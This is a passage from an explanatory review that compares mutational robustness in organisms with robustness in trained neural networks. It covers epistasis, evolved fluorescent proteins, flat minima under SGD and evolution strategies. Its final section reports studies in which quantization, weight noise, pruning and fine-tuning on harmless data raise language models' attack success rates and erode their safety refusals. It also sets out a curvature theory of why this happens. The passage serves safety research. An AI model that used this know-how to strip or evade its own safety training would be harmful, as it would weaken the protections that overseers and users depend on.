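Epistasis alone can make mutations more harmful as fitness rises, so none of these results requires selection for or against robustness. *Epistasis and evolution* (Johnson, Reddy and Desai, 2023) reviews two kinds of explanation for this pattern.

One reason mutations can do more harm in a fitter genotype is statistical. The fitter genotype has more favourable interactions between genes for a random change to spoil. Suppose fitness depends on 100 interactions, each of which adds or subtracts one unit, and a new mutation reverses ten of them at random. In a mediocre genotype with 50 favourable interactions, the mutation on average spoils five and repairs five, so fitness stays the same. In a fitter genotype with 70, it on average spoils seven, which lowers fitness by 14 units, and repairs three, which raises it by six, for a net loss of eight units.

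This explanation works best when a mutation interacts with many genetic differences, although the review describes an experiment with ten yeast mutations in which about five to ten interactions were enough. The explanation would account for the steep trend in the crossed yeast strains, which differ at tens of thousands of sites, and the weaker trend in the evolved strains, which differ by tens or hundreds of mutations. In Johnson and Desai's data, fitness alone explained on average 18% to 19% of the variation in an insertion's effect. A model that let the effect change whenever an interacting mutation might have spread through a population explained 41% to 54%, so much of the overall trend seems to be the sum of many specific interactions.

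The other explanation is functional. Johnson and Desai compare a cell to a car factory in which the engine team is much slower than the wheel team. An idle wheel worker hardly matters, because finished wheels are already waiting for engines. If the engine team buys a robot and catches up, the same idle worker holds up the whole line.

Kacser and Burns's formula for a chain of enzymes shows the size of this effect. The flux is inversely proportional to the sum of 1/e, where e is the activity of each enzyme. Suppose nine enzymes have an activity of 1 and the tenth has an activity of 0.1, so the sum is 9 + 10 = 19. If selection then raises the slow enzyme's activity to 1, the sum falls to 10 and the flux rises by 90%. The table gives the effect of further mutations on the flux.

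| Mutation | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Halves one of the nine fast enzymes | −5% | −9% |
| Halves the slow enzyme | −34% | −9% |
| Doubles the slow enzyme | +36% | +5% |

Harmful mutations in the nine other enzymes now do almost twice as much damage. Averaged over all ten enzymes, the loss from halving one rises from 7.9% to 9.1%. Adaptation has made the chain less robust overall, without any selection on robustness.

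Johnson and Desai speculate that yeast at 30 °C adapted mainly by improving the basic components of growth. These components have to keep pace with one another, so improving one can make the others more critical. At 37 °C, many helpful mutations may instead have improved heat tolerance, which need not have this effect. This does not explain why the strains adapted to 30 °C showed no trend when tested at 37 °C, unless different components limit growth at that temperature.

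The same arithmetic might explain the result for bacterial RNA polymerase. After selection improved the enzyme, both harmful and helpful mutations to it had milder effects. *Rapid Adaptation Often Occurs through Mutations to the Most Highly Conserved Positions* (2022) describes the core RNA polymerase genes as a leading example of genes that change when bacteria adapt. If the polymerase had been a bottleneck and adaptation relieved it, further changes to the enzyme would matter less, while changes elsewhere might matter more. This is a conjecture, and the polymerase study leaves open whether the cause was adaptive.

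Comparing bacteria with their frozen ancestors shows whether robustness changed, but not whether selection for robustness played a part. If adaptation tends to make mutations more harmful, a small gain from selection for robustness could have cancelled an equal loss, leaving the bacteria's harmful tail nearly constant. It would be better to compare strains that became equally fit at different mutation rates, since only selection for robustness should depend strongly on the rate. Wilke and co-workers came close to that design with digital organisms.

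### Selection for a brighter protein

Some mutations improve both fitness and robustness, so selection for one need not conflict with selection for the other. Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) found five such mutations in a yellow fluorescent protein that they evolved in *E. coli* (*Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*).

The experiment had two phases. In each of the first four rounds, the team introduced an average of 0.84 amino-acid changes per protein, then applied strong, weak or no selection for yellow fluorescence. Strong selection kept only the brightest 20% or so of cells, while weak selection kept any cell that glowed visibly above the background. Each treatment had four populations. In the second phase, all the populations went through four more rounds, now with strong selection for green fluorescence.

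Yellow fluorescence rose by 92.5% under strong selection and fell to less than 5% of its original level without selection. At the end of the first phase, the team mutated all the populations again to measure their robustness. The share of cells that still glowed yellow was 1.24 times as high in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones, and 13 times as high as in the unselected ones.

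The descendants were more robust than their ancestor mostly because they folded better. Fewer than half of the proteins that the researchers deliberately unfolded had refolded correctly after 24 hours, so folding had plenty of room to improve. Five mutations that became more common under strong selection helped the protein fold or stay dissolved in the cell. When the team put each one into the ancestor, which was still available, and then added random mutations, more of the resulting variants still glowed than when it mutated the ancestor alone.

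To test whether robustness itself was selected, the researchers compared each mutation's benefit with and without additional random mutations. One of them, F47L, increased the share of green-glowing cells by 6.7% alone and by 39% when other mutations were present. Most of its benefit therefore came from helping the protein tolerate those other mutations. The same was true of all five mutations, and robustness contributed more than 75% of the benefit on average.

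That fits the adaptive hypothesis, but only at the experiment's very high mutation rate. Suppose the benefit from robustness is proportional to the mutation rate, and that a natural gene acquires one amino-acid change per million copies. For F47L, this benefit would then shrink from about 32 percentage points to less than a millionth, while the 6.7% gain in fluorescing cells would remain. If natural selection favoured fluorescence, the mutation would still spread, but its robustness would be a by-product, as the intrinsic hypothesis proposes. Zheng and colleagues also expect the direct benefit to let such mutations accumulate at much lower mutation rates.

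Comparing strong and weak selection cannot separate these causes either. A strict threshold favours brighter proteins, but it also removes slightly damaged mutants that a lenient threshold would keep, so it strengthens selection for both function and robustness.

Selection for function does not always increase robustness. *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme* (2012) reports that an RNA enzyme became less robust under directional selection, which pushes a trait in one direction. A new or altered function may require changes that make a molecule more fragile, whereas the yellow protein could improve its existing function by folding better.

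### Does robustness help later adaptation?

In the second phase, the strongly selected populations evolved green fluorescence fastest. One might expect robustness to reduce evolvability, the capacity to produce new, useful phenotypes, because a robust population has fewer mutants with a new phenotype. The strongly selected populations also started with less genetic variety than the weakly selected ones. Only two mutations shifted the colour from yellow to green, and both were initially rarer in the strongly selected populations.

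Green variants spread faster among proteins that fold easily because more of them survived the damage from other mutations. In each round, a protein had about a 53% chance of acquiring at least one new mutation, and the team calculated that other mutations should arise 412 times as often as the two that changed the colour. A green variant would therefore usually carry damage from other mutations, and a protein that folds easily can still work with some of this damage.

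Robust viruses can have the same advantage. Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, exposed robust and fragile populations to repeated heat shocks at 45 °C. The robust populations adapted faster and tolerated heat better by the end. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* compared two programs of similar fitness in an environment that rewarded new tasks. About 6.6% of mutations were helpful in the robust program and 0.3% in the fragile one. However, these programs were the most extreme cases the researchers had found, and the initial supply of helpful mutations does not determine how far a population eventually adapts.

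Robustness can help future adaptation without having evolved for that reason. The mutations that improved the fluorescent protein's folding spread in the first phase, when green fluorescence gave no advantage, so the later benefit cannot explain their spread. Selection favours what helps a lineage under present conditions, and a mutation that would be useful in a thousand generations may disappear long before then.

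Selection can favour evolvability, at least when whole lineages compete and the need for change keeps returning. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett and colleagues, 2025), bacterial lineages had to switch repeatedly between phenotypes, and a lineage that failed to switch could die out and be replaced by another. The lineages that survived to the end had evolved mutation-prone DNA sequences in a key gene, which let them switch quickly. But they succeeded by mutating more often in a useful place, not by tolerating mutations better. For robustness to evolve in this way, robust lineages would have to adapt faster each time conditions changed and survive the periods in between. None of the experiments above tested this.

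### What happens to a trait behind a buffer

Frank (2007) argues in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* that a buffer that adds robustness also weakens selection on the trait it protects, so the trait tends to get worse.

Suppose a trait fails in 10% of individuals, and a buffer prevents nine in ten of those failures, reducing the rate to 1%. A mutation then produces a version of the trait that needs fewer resources but would fail in 40% of individuals without the buffer. Before the buffer existed, this version would have raised the failure rate by 30 percentage points. With the buffer, it raises the rate by only three, from 1% to 4%. Selection favours the new version if the resources it saves increase fitness by more than the extra failures reduce it.

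Frank's own model concerns a receptor that has to respond to one kind of molecule and ignore similar ones, which fall off the receptor sooner. A cell can reduce false signals with a more selective receptor or by waiting longer before it responds, so that more of the wrong molecules have time to fall off. For each binding, the ratio of the chance of a correct signal to that of a false one is

exp(δτ),

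where δ measures how selective the receptor is and τ is the length of the delay. A receptor with δ = 1 and a delay of 2 gives a ratio of about 7.4. So does a receptor half as selective with a delay of 4. Neither quantity increases without limit, because a selective receptor is costly and a long delay also loses correct signals. When false signals become more damaging in the model, the delay lengthens, and the receptor ends up less selective than it would have become if the delay had stayed fixed.

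The whole system still works better with the buffer than without it. Frank calls the decline of the protected part maladaptation. In Frank's comparison, glasses could let natural eyesight deteriorate over many generations, even while people who wear them see better than their ancestors did. Further buffers may then evolve on top of the first, while the parts beneath them become less reliable and need fewer resources.

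A protected trait can decline because selection favours a design that uses fewer resources, or because harmful mutations accumulate when they do little damage. Frank expects the first to matter more, since mutation is usually a weak force. The spare gene copies described earlier declined in the second way, but at an artificially high mutation rate. The long-term *E. coli* populations, which evolved without antibiotics and so gained no benefit from resistance, offer a rough parallel to the first. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (2019) found that they became more susceptible, mostly within the first 2,000 generations, and that populations with high mutation rates lost no more resistance than the rest. This suggests that resistance fell as a side effect of helpful mutations rather than through the slow decay of unused genes. However, a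 medium without antibiotics is not a buffer, and the result does not show that resistance had reduced fitness.

The fluorescent protein provides a more direct test of the second route. Four mutations that seriously weakened the green protein still became common in at least one population. More than 85% of the variants with one of these mutations also had at least one of the five that improved folding, so robustness apparently helped these harmful mutations persist. But robustness hid the damage only partly, and strong selection could still remove the worst mutations. At the end of the first phase, mutations that cut the protein short were about half as common in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones.

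Frank's argument also complicates experiments that remove a buffer to see what it does. In the example above, the buffer originally reduced failures by nine percentage points, from 10% to 1%. After the version of the trait that uses fewer resources has spread, removing the buffer raises failures by 36 points, from 4% to 40%. The larger figure measures how much the organism now depends on the buffer, and it overstates the buffer's original benefit by a factor of four.

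## Does gradient-based training favour robust networks?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. The loss measures how bad the network's answers are on a set of examples, and training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Calculating the gradient over all the examples would take too long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore uses a small random batch of examples at each step:

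new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on the batch),

where η is the learning rate.

If a network's weights correspond to a genotype, its behaviour to a phenotype and low loss to high fitness, each explanation of biological robustness has a possible counterpart in training. Training might penalise weights that tolerate change badly, as in the adaptive hypothesis. Disturbances to the inputs or neurons during training might protect against changes in the weights as a byproduct, as in the congruent hypothesis. Or most weight settings that perform the task might tolerate change anyway, which would make the robustness intrinsic.

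### How much harm does weight noise do?

Suppose that training has reached a minimum, where the loss is L, and we add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so for small changes the rise in the loss depends on how sharply the loss curves. Averaged over the noise, the loss becomes approximately

L + (σ²/2) × tr(H).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. The other entries of H do not contribute because the noise in one weight is unrelated to the noise in any other.

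With σ = 0.05, the loss rises by 0.0125 at a minimum with a trace of 10 and by 1.25 at one with a trace of 1,000, though the formula is only a rough guide for a change as large as the second. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. A rise of 0.0125 therefore reduces that probability by about 1%, and a rise of 1.25 reduces it by about 71%. Researchers call a minimum with low curvature flat and one with high curvature sharp. A flat minimum corresponds to a wide part of de Visser and colleagues' plateau.

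### Why gradient noise might lead to flat minima

Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so SGD jitters around a minimum and sometimes leaves it. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculated how long this takes. Near a minimum, the noise in the gradient is roughly proportional to the curvature, a relationship they confirmed in a small trained network that recognises handwritten digits. SGD therefore jitters most in sharp valleys, and along their steepest directions. Apart from a factor that matters less, the average time it takes to escape from a valley is

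exp[(2BΔL/η) × (s/Hₐ + (1 − s)/H_b)],

where B is the batch size and ΔL is the height of the pass that leads out of the valley. Hₐ and H_b are the sizes of the curvature at the bottom of the valley and at the pass, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route.

If 2BΔL/η = 10, s = 1/2 and H_b = 1, the exponent is 10 in a flat valley with Hₐ = 1 and 5.5 in a sharp one with Hₐ = 10, so the network stays about 90 times as long in the flat valley. Making the batches four times as large multiplies the escape time from the sharp valley by about 15 million, so the network may never leave it. This agrees with a 2017 report by Nitish Keskar and co-workers that training with large batches tends to end in sharper minima.

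Xie and colleagues also considered noise that is equally strong everywhere, which gives flat valleys a much smaller advantage. In one dimension, the network stays only ten times as long in a valley with a hundredth of the curvature, because that valley is ten times as wide and so contains ten times as many low-loss settings. A random sample of good settings would favour wide valleys for the same reason, so this part of the effect is intrinsic. The much larger, exponential part comes from how SGD's noise varies with curvature.

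The calculation assumes that escapes are rare and that a pass separates the valleys. But Felix Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that nearly flat paths connect the minima of deep networks, so a network may be able to move between minima without crossing a pass.

### Flatness depends on the scale of the weights

One simple network has two weights and multiplies its input by w₁, then by w₂. If it is trained to return an input of 1 unchanged, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss and compute the same function. But the trace of the Hessian H is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1).

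Laurent Dinh and co-workers pointed out in 2017 that similar rescaling can make almost any minimum of a deep network's loss look as sharp as one likes without changing the network's outputs. Curvature alone therefore cannot explain why some networks do better than others on new examples, which is what most research on flat minima has tried to explain.

The objection matters less for durability. Noise with σ = 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the loss at (1, 1) and 0.125 at (10, 0.1), so the second setting is more fragile to this kind of noise. But if the noise is 5% of each weight's size, the two settings are equally robust, so robustness depends on the type of disturbance, as it does in organisms.

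Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, propose measuring sharpness by the trace of G⁻¹H, which rescaling leaves unchanged. G, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to its weights. Rescaling changes G and H in the same way, so the changes cancel. They derive that SGD tends toward minima that are flat by this measure. In small image networks, the measure tracked performance on new examples better than ordinary curvature did. However, they had to estimate G, and rescaling somewhat affects their estimate.

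Xie and colleagues' argument also has a theoretical difficulty, because it relies on G and H being nearly equal close to a minimum. If they were exactly equal, the new measure would equal the number of weights at every minimum, and SGD could not favour one minimum over another. The measure also gives (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) the same value, so it cannot predict which of them better withstands noise of a fixed size.

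### Flatness or small fluctuations?

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGD favours flat minima only under special conditions. The paper starts from the established result that SGD behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus a small penalty on the squared size of the batch gradients. Among solutions with the same loss, SGD therefore drifts towards those whose gradients vary least from batch to batch.

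The two-weight network shows why this can look like a preference for flatness. Suppose the labels, the target answers in the training data, contain random errors. An error of e produces a gradient whose squared size is e²(w₁² + w₂²). The curvature is also w₁² + w₂², so the setting with the smallest gradient fluctuations, (1, 1), is also the flattest.

With several outputs, the two can come apart. Xu and colleagues solved the case of deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, and found that SGD chooses the flattest solution if and only if the label noise is the same in every output. Otherwise it accepts more curvature in the outputs with little noise in exchange for smaller fluctuations in the noisy ones. For a very deep network with two outputs, their formula gives a sharpness of

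(1 + r)(1 + 1/r)/4

times the lowest possible value, where r is the ratio between the standard deviations of the noise in the two outputs. If r is 10, the network ends up about three times as sharp as necessary, and if r is 100, about 25 times.

More uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in the nonlinear networks that Xu and colleagues trained, including transformers, the type of network behind language models. In the linear network, the drift towards sharpness stopped when they switched from random batches to the whole data set, which is good evidence that batch noise caused it. They suggest that language models may be especially prone to this, because a word such as "the" is often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. This is plausible, but they did not test it on a large language model.

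That theory applies to small learning rates. A large learning rate limits sharpness in another way. Along a direction with curvature h, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the network moves further away with every step if h is above 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, it cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 200. In practice, the curvature often rises during training until it is near this limit. The limit rules out the sharpest minima, which is much weaker than a general preference for flat ones.

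The dispute was still open in 2026. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that SGD favours flat minima. Their paper appeared four months after Xu and colleagues', but it uses a different measure of sharpness and assumes that training reduces the loss to zero, which the label noise in Xu and colleagues' model makes impossible.

### One network is not a population

Ordinary training updates a single model with no competitors, so it resembles a population that has only one genotype at a time. Such a population gains no robustness by drifting over a neutral network.

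Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) made the comparison precise in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They considered a single network whose weights all mutate by small random amounts with standard deviation σ. Their procedure always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises the loss by ΔU with probability exp(−βΔU), where a larger β makes acceptance less likely. For small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise of equal strength in all directions.

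Keeping the old weights after a failure matches the rule Bloom and colleagues used for their single-sequence enzyme lines, which lost robustness. Uniform noise favours flat valleys only because they are wide. Any stronger bias towards flatness in ordinary training must come from something this model of evolution lacks, such as SGD's uneven noise or the limit the learning rate sets on sharpness.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) also derives an equivalence between SGD and a class of evolutionary algorithms. But it assumes that the population size times the mutation rate is below 1. Under that condition a biological population also moves like a single walker, so the result does not restore the population argument.

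### When networks do compete

Evolution strategies train a network by making randomly altered copies of it at each step, testing them, and moving the weights towards the copies that did well. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that this maximises the average performance of the copies, which can differ from that of the network at their centre. For small noise, it amounts to minimising L + (σ²/2) × tr(H), so sharpness counts against a network directly. In one of their test landscapes, the reward rises along a narrowing path. Gradient ascent followed the path to its end, but an evolution strategy with large noise stopped where too many of its copies would have fallen off.

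The team then compared networks of about 167,000 weights that made a simulated humanoid walk. They were trained with an evolution strategy, with TRPO (a gradient-based reinforcement learning method), or with a genetic algorithm that made mutated copies of the best 5% of 12,501 networks. All had reached about the same score. When the researchers added noise with σ = 0.02 to the weights, the networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The evolution strategy had added noise of this size throughout training and rewarded tolerance of it, so this robustness is adaptive.

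The genetic algorithm resembles natural selection most closely, yet its networks were the most fragile. They did worse than the TRPO networks even when the researchers reduced the noise to the amount used in their own training, about a ninth as large. Competition between networks is evidently not enough to make them robust. Lehman and colleagues note that robustness is often only a second-order effect in such algorithms, because a network's own score decides whether it leaves copies, and the quality of its mutants matters only a generation later. One weakness of the comparison is that noise of a fixed size does more harm to networks that rely on small weights, and the three methods may have produced weights of different typical sizes.

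In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024), Shvartzman and Ram let 1,000 networks evolve for 6,000 generations. A 100-bit genotype encoded each network's design. Each network learned to classify handwritten digits and to copy genotypes, and any errors it made in copying its own genotype became its offspring's mutations. Networks that classified better had more offspring, but some mutations were lethal because the resulting program would not run. Lethal mutations became rarer and average mutational robustness rose, which Shvartzman and Ram interpret as survival of the flattest.

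Robustness plausibly brought a direct benefit here. By the end, the networks averaged 0.04 mutations per copy, so population size times mutation rate was about 40, well above the threshold of 1. But at that mutation rate, even complete protection from lethal mutations could make up for a reproductive disadvantage of only about 4%, far smaller than in the contests where a robust type beats one that reproduces much faster. The fitness measure also includes the share of offspring that survive, so fewer lethal mutations raise both fitness and robustness.

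More importantly for trained behaviour, the offspring inherited only the design. Each network started with new random weights and learned by gradient descent. The experiment therefore shows that designs can become robust to mutation, but it doesn't show whether trained weights can.

### Dropout and varied data

Many training methods disturb the network without changing its weights. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. Data augmentation alters the training examples, such as by cropping or flipping images. Because these disturbances do not persist in the network, they resemble environmental disturbances in biology. If the congruent hypothesis applied to networks, training with these methods should also make a network more tolerant of changes to its weights.

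Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, found such a link in a model of evolution. In each generation, every individual faced an environment drawn at random from a fixed set, much as SGD draws a batch of examples. Genotypes whose fitness varied greatly between environments did worse than their average fitness would suggest. The populations gained more generalists and more genotypes that lose little fitness through mutation. Ferretti and colleagues compare this to training in which each batch comes from a single kind of data. If every batch mixes all kinds, as is common, the differences between the kinds largely average out and the effect disappears.

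Kucharavy and colleagues tested dropout in a small digit-recognition network. A wide version trained with dropout and batches of four images reached flatter minima than versions trained without dropout on batches of 128. The flatter network was also more robust to corrupted images. It had learned more redundant features, so it could lose some and still recognise a digit. Congruence predicts this, but dropout and batch size changed together, so either could have caused the flatness.

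The largest of these comparisons suggests the opposite. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained several types of image network with and without data augmentation and other common training aids. Augmentation often led to sharper minima, even by measures that are unaffected by rescaling whole layers, while the networks became more accurate and handled corrupted images better. The networks thus became more robust to disturbed inputs but more sensitive to changes in their weights, at least by these measures.

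Part of this increase in sharpness may reflect lower confidence. When a network gives the right answer a probability p, the curvature of the usual loss is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about nine times as high at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.99. Networks trained without augmentation can become almost certain about every training example, which makes their minima look flat. Measuring how many answers change when noise is added to the weights would avoid this problem.

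Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima. At each step, it looks for a nearby setting of the weights where the loss is especially high and uses the gradient from there. The minima it reached were often sharper than those of ordinary training. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning in language models and presents this as the method's first use in post-training, the stage that follows general training on text. Until recently, then, developers had rarely made flatness an explicit aim at this stage, and those who do still need to check that the resulting minima are flat.

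### Spare capacity and self-repair

Most modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many settings of those weights give the same behaviour. Kucharavy and colleagues' results suggest that this spare capacity does not make a network robust on its own, and that something in the training has to make the network use its extra neurons for redundancy. When they also trained the wide network without dropout and with large batches, its minima were sharp, like those of a narrow network trained the same way.

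Large language models also show a form of self-repair. Researchers can ablate part of a model, meaning they remove or replace its output, to see how the rest responds. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and co-workers reported that when they ablated one of a language model's attention layers, which combine information from different words, later layers partly made up for the loss. This resembles a yeast cell that grows normally without one of its genes. It happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training, so the compensation did not come from training with missing parts.

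Some of this compensation comes from rescaling. The layers of such models add their outputs to a running total, which the model rescales to a standard size before it chooses a word. Suppose two parts contribute at right angles, with sizes 3 and 4, so the total has size 5. If a researcher removes the part of size 3, the total shrinks to 4, and rescaling makes the remaining part 25% larger than it was before the removal. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda identified this effect in 2024 as one cause of self-repair, along with small groups of neurons that respond when an earlier part is missing. They also found that the repair is incomplete and varies greatly between prompts.

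The rescaling effect is a good candidate for intrinsic robustness, because designers included rescaling to make training more stable. The origin of the compensating neurons is less clear. To tell whether training favours them, researchers would need a reference state, such as a random sample of networks that perform equally well. Kikuchi could draw such a sample for networks with 120 links, but nobody can for a language model with billions of weights. Ablation is also a special kind of damage, and a model that still performs well without one layer may be sensitive to small changes in all of them.

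### Random noise and fine-tuning

The weight changes discussed so far have been random. Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on new data, moves the weights in a direction chosen to lower a new loss. This makes it more like selection for a different trait than like mutation.

Random noise can move a network's weights much further than a targeted change that does the same damage. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along ten directions and none along the rest, so that tr(H) is 1,000. Random noise with σ = 0.05 moves the weights a distance of about 50 and adds 1.25 to the loss. Nearly all of that movement is in harmless directions. A change aimed along one of the ten sensitive directions adds the same amount to the loss over a distance of 0.16, about one three-hundredth as far.

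Survival of the flattest relies on random mutation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the effect for mutations that are equally likely in opposite directions. In ten dimensions, a fitness peak ten times as wide as a typical mutation keeps about 61% of its maximum growth rate, while a peak as wide as the mutation keeps less than 1%. Harris argues that this model does not suit AI systems that design their successors, because their changes would be directed and practically irreversible. Fine-tuning makes much smaller changes, but they are also directed.

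A comparison of two ways to fine-tune a language model shows that the distance and direction the weights move both matter. Evolution strategies had recently become an alternative to reinforcement learning for fine-tuning, as in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to teach a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve number puzzles. The two reached similar accuracy, 53% with the evolution strategy and 56% with GRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. But after 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO, which had left about 95% of them practically unchanged.

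The researchers also tracked an older skill, choosing a sensible ending for a short description. It stayed stable under GRPO but fell by about 10% under the evolution strategy, and it kept falling after the puzzle score levelled off at around 200 steps. Each step of the evolution strategy used only 30 altered copies of the model to estimate a direction among 1.5 billion weights, so most of the movement was probably random with respect to the puzzles. GRPO often includes a penalty for departing from the original model's answers, which may have helped preserve the older skill.

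The evolution strategy, which had produced the most robust walking networks, did not preserve this skill. It favours weights that tolerate noise on the task it rewards, and here it rewarded only the puzzles. A method that makes one behaviour robust can therefore damage another outside its objective.

GRPO's small changes left an unrelated skill intact, but an equally small change could remove a behaviour if the new data rewarded the opposite. Robustness to random change may offer little protection against such directed change. Zheng and colleagues' more robust fluorescent proteins changed colour faster than the others once selection favoured green. In Kucharavy and colleagues' experiment, flatness apparently did not speed up directed change, since networks with flatter minima were no faster than the rest at learning two digits missing from their earlier training. However, that test did not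 measure how quickly networks lose something they have already learned.

A flat minimum could still delay the loss of a behaviour. If the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning is a hundredth as large, the weights have to move ten times as far to do the same damage to the old behaviour. But fine-tuning can continue for more steps. If its data reward answering dangerous requests, for example, each step moves the weights further from the values at which the model declined them.

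## Does safety behaviour last by default, or only when training aims at it?

Language models first learn from general text in a long stage called pretraining. Developers usually then teach safety behaviour, such as declining dangerous requests, in a much shorter stage. Later changes to the model's weights may weaken that behaviour. Researchers often measure this by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A second AI model usually judges the responses. The studies use different requests and judges, so their rates are comparable only within a study. Most of the tested models have between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

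### Noise, rounding and pruning

Random changes to the weights weaken safety gradually. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained open model from Meta, on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The intact model's attack success rate was 10.7%. Adding random noise to every weight raised it to 14.7% at the lowest noise level tested and 16.7% at the highest.

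Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, did more damage. It lets the model run on fewer computing resources but rounds its weights. The attack success rate was 21.0% with 4-bit weights, and 25.7% when the activations, the signals that pass between layers, were also reduced to 4 bits.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits and adding the weakest noise reduced the model's general ability by similar amounts. Average accuracy on 11 ordinary tests fell from 67.8% to 65.3% with rounding and to 64.9% with noise. But rounding raised the attack success rate by 10.3 percentage points, compared with only 4.0 for noise. Tolerance of random noise is therefore a poor guide to tolerance of rounding, even though neither change is aimed at safety.

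Results under the strongest disturbances are harder to interpret. With heavy noise in the activations, the attack success rate was 23% according to HarmBench's classifier but 63% according to another AI judge, Llama Guard 3. General accuracy had fallen to 51.8%. A model this impaired may neither refuse nor give a useful answer, and the two judges may score such replies differently.

The effect of pruning, or deleting weights, depends on which weights are deleted. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Boyi Wei and co-workers removed 3% of a model's weights. Safety collapsed when they removed weights that mattered for it, but removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. This fits the general difference between random and directed changes to a network.

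### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response rose from 1.4% to 25.5% in Llama-3.1 8B, from 0 to 24.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0 to 21.4% in Llama-2 7B. The team used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

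Four members of that team also worked on *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models on several tasks in turn: Dolly, mathematics problems, medical questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% before any fine-tuning to an average of 36.7% over the four stages in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.2% to 44.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average was 16.6%.

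The damage varies greatly between models. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models on only 100 mathematics problems, then had an AI judge rate their responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. When all the weights could change, the score of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while that of Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the Llama model scored 1.10 after fine-tuning on either the mathematics problems or a set of dialogue summaries, slightly below its original 1.11. These two results are exceptions to Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

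### How curvature could turn harmless training towards safety

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can damage safety behaviour. This is surprising if safety depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, because such training should almost always miss them, as random noise does. Springer and colleagues argue that the direction of training changes as the weights move, so an update that starts out harmless may not stay harmless.

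The theory has three conditions. Safety must depend on a small set of directions in which the loss curves sharply. The first fine-tuning steps must be nearly at right angles to those directions. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss must then bend the path of training towards those directions.

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Suppose that the new task depends mainly on y, safety depends on x, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

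−y + 0.1xy.

The gradient with respect to x is 0.1y, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only y. But as y grows, so does the gradient with respect to x. After a training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), y is about t and x is about −0.05t². If moving x raises the loss on safety data by 50x², the damage is about

50 × (0.05t²)² = 0.125t⁴.

The damage rises from 0.125 at t = 1 to 2 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Such growth could look like a sudden collapse after a period of stability. If the first steps already point partly along the sensitive directions, the damage starts immediately and grows with t².

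The proof covers early training. It treats training as smooth movement along the gradient, without the noise of random batches, and assumes that the model's safety behaviour is initially perfect, though Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions would also do. They call the decline inevitable, but that is true only if the curvature bends the path towards the sensitive directions. They did not measure whether it does, because the calculation requires too much computation for models of this size.

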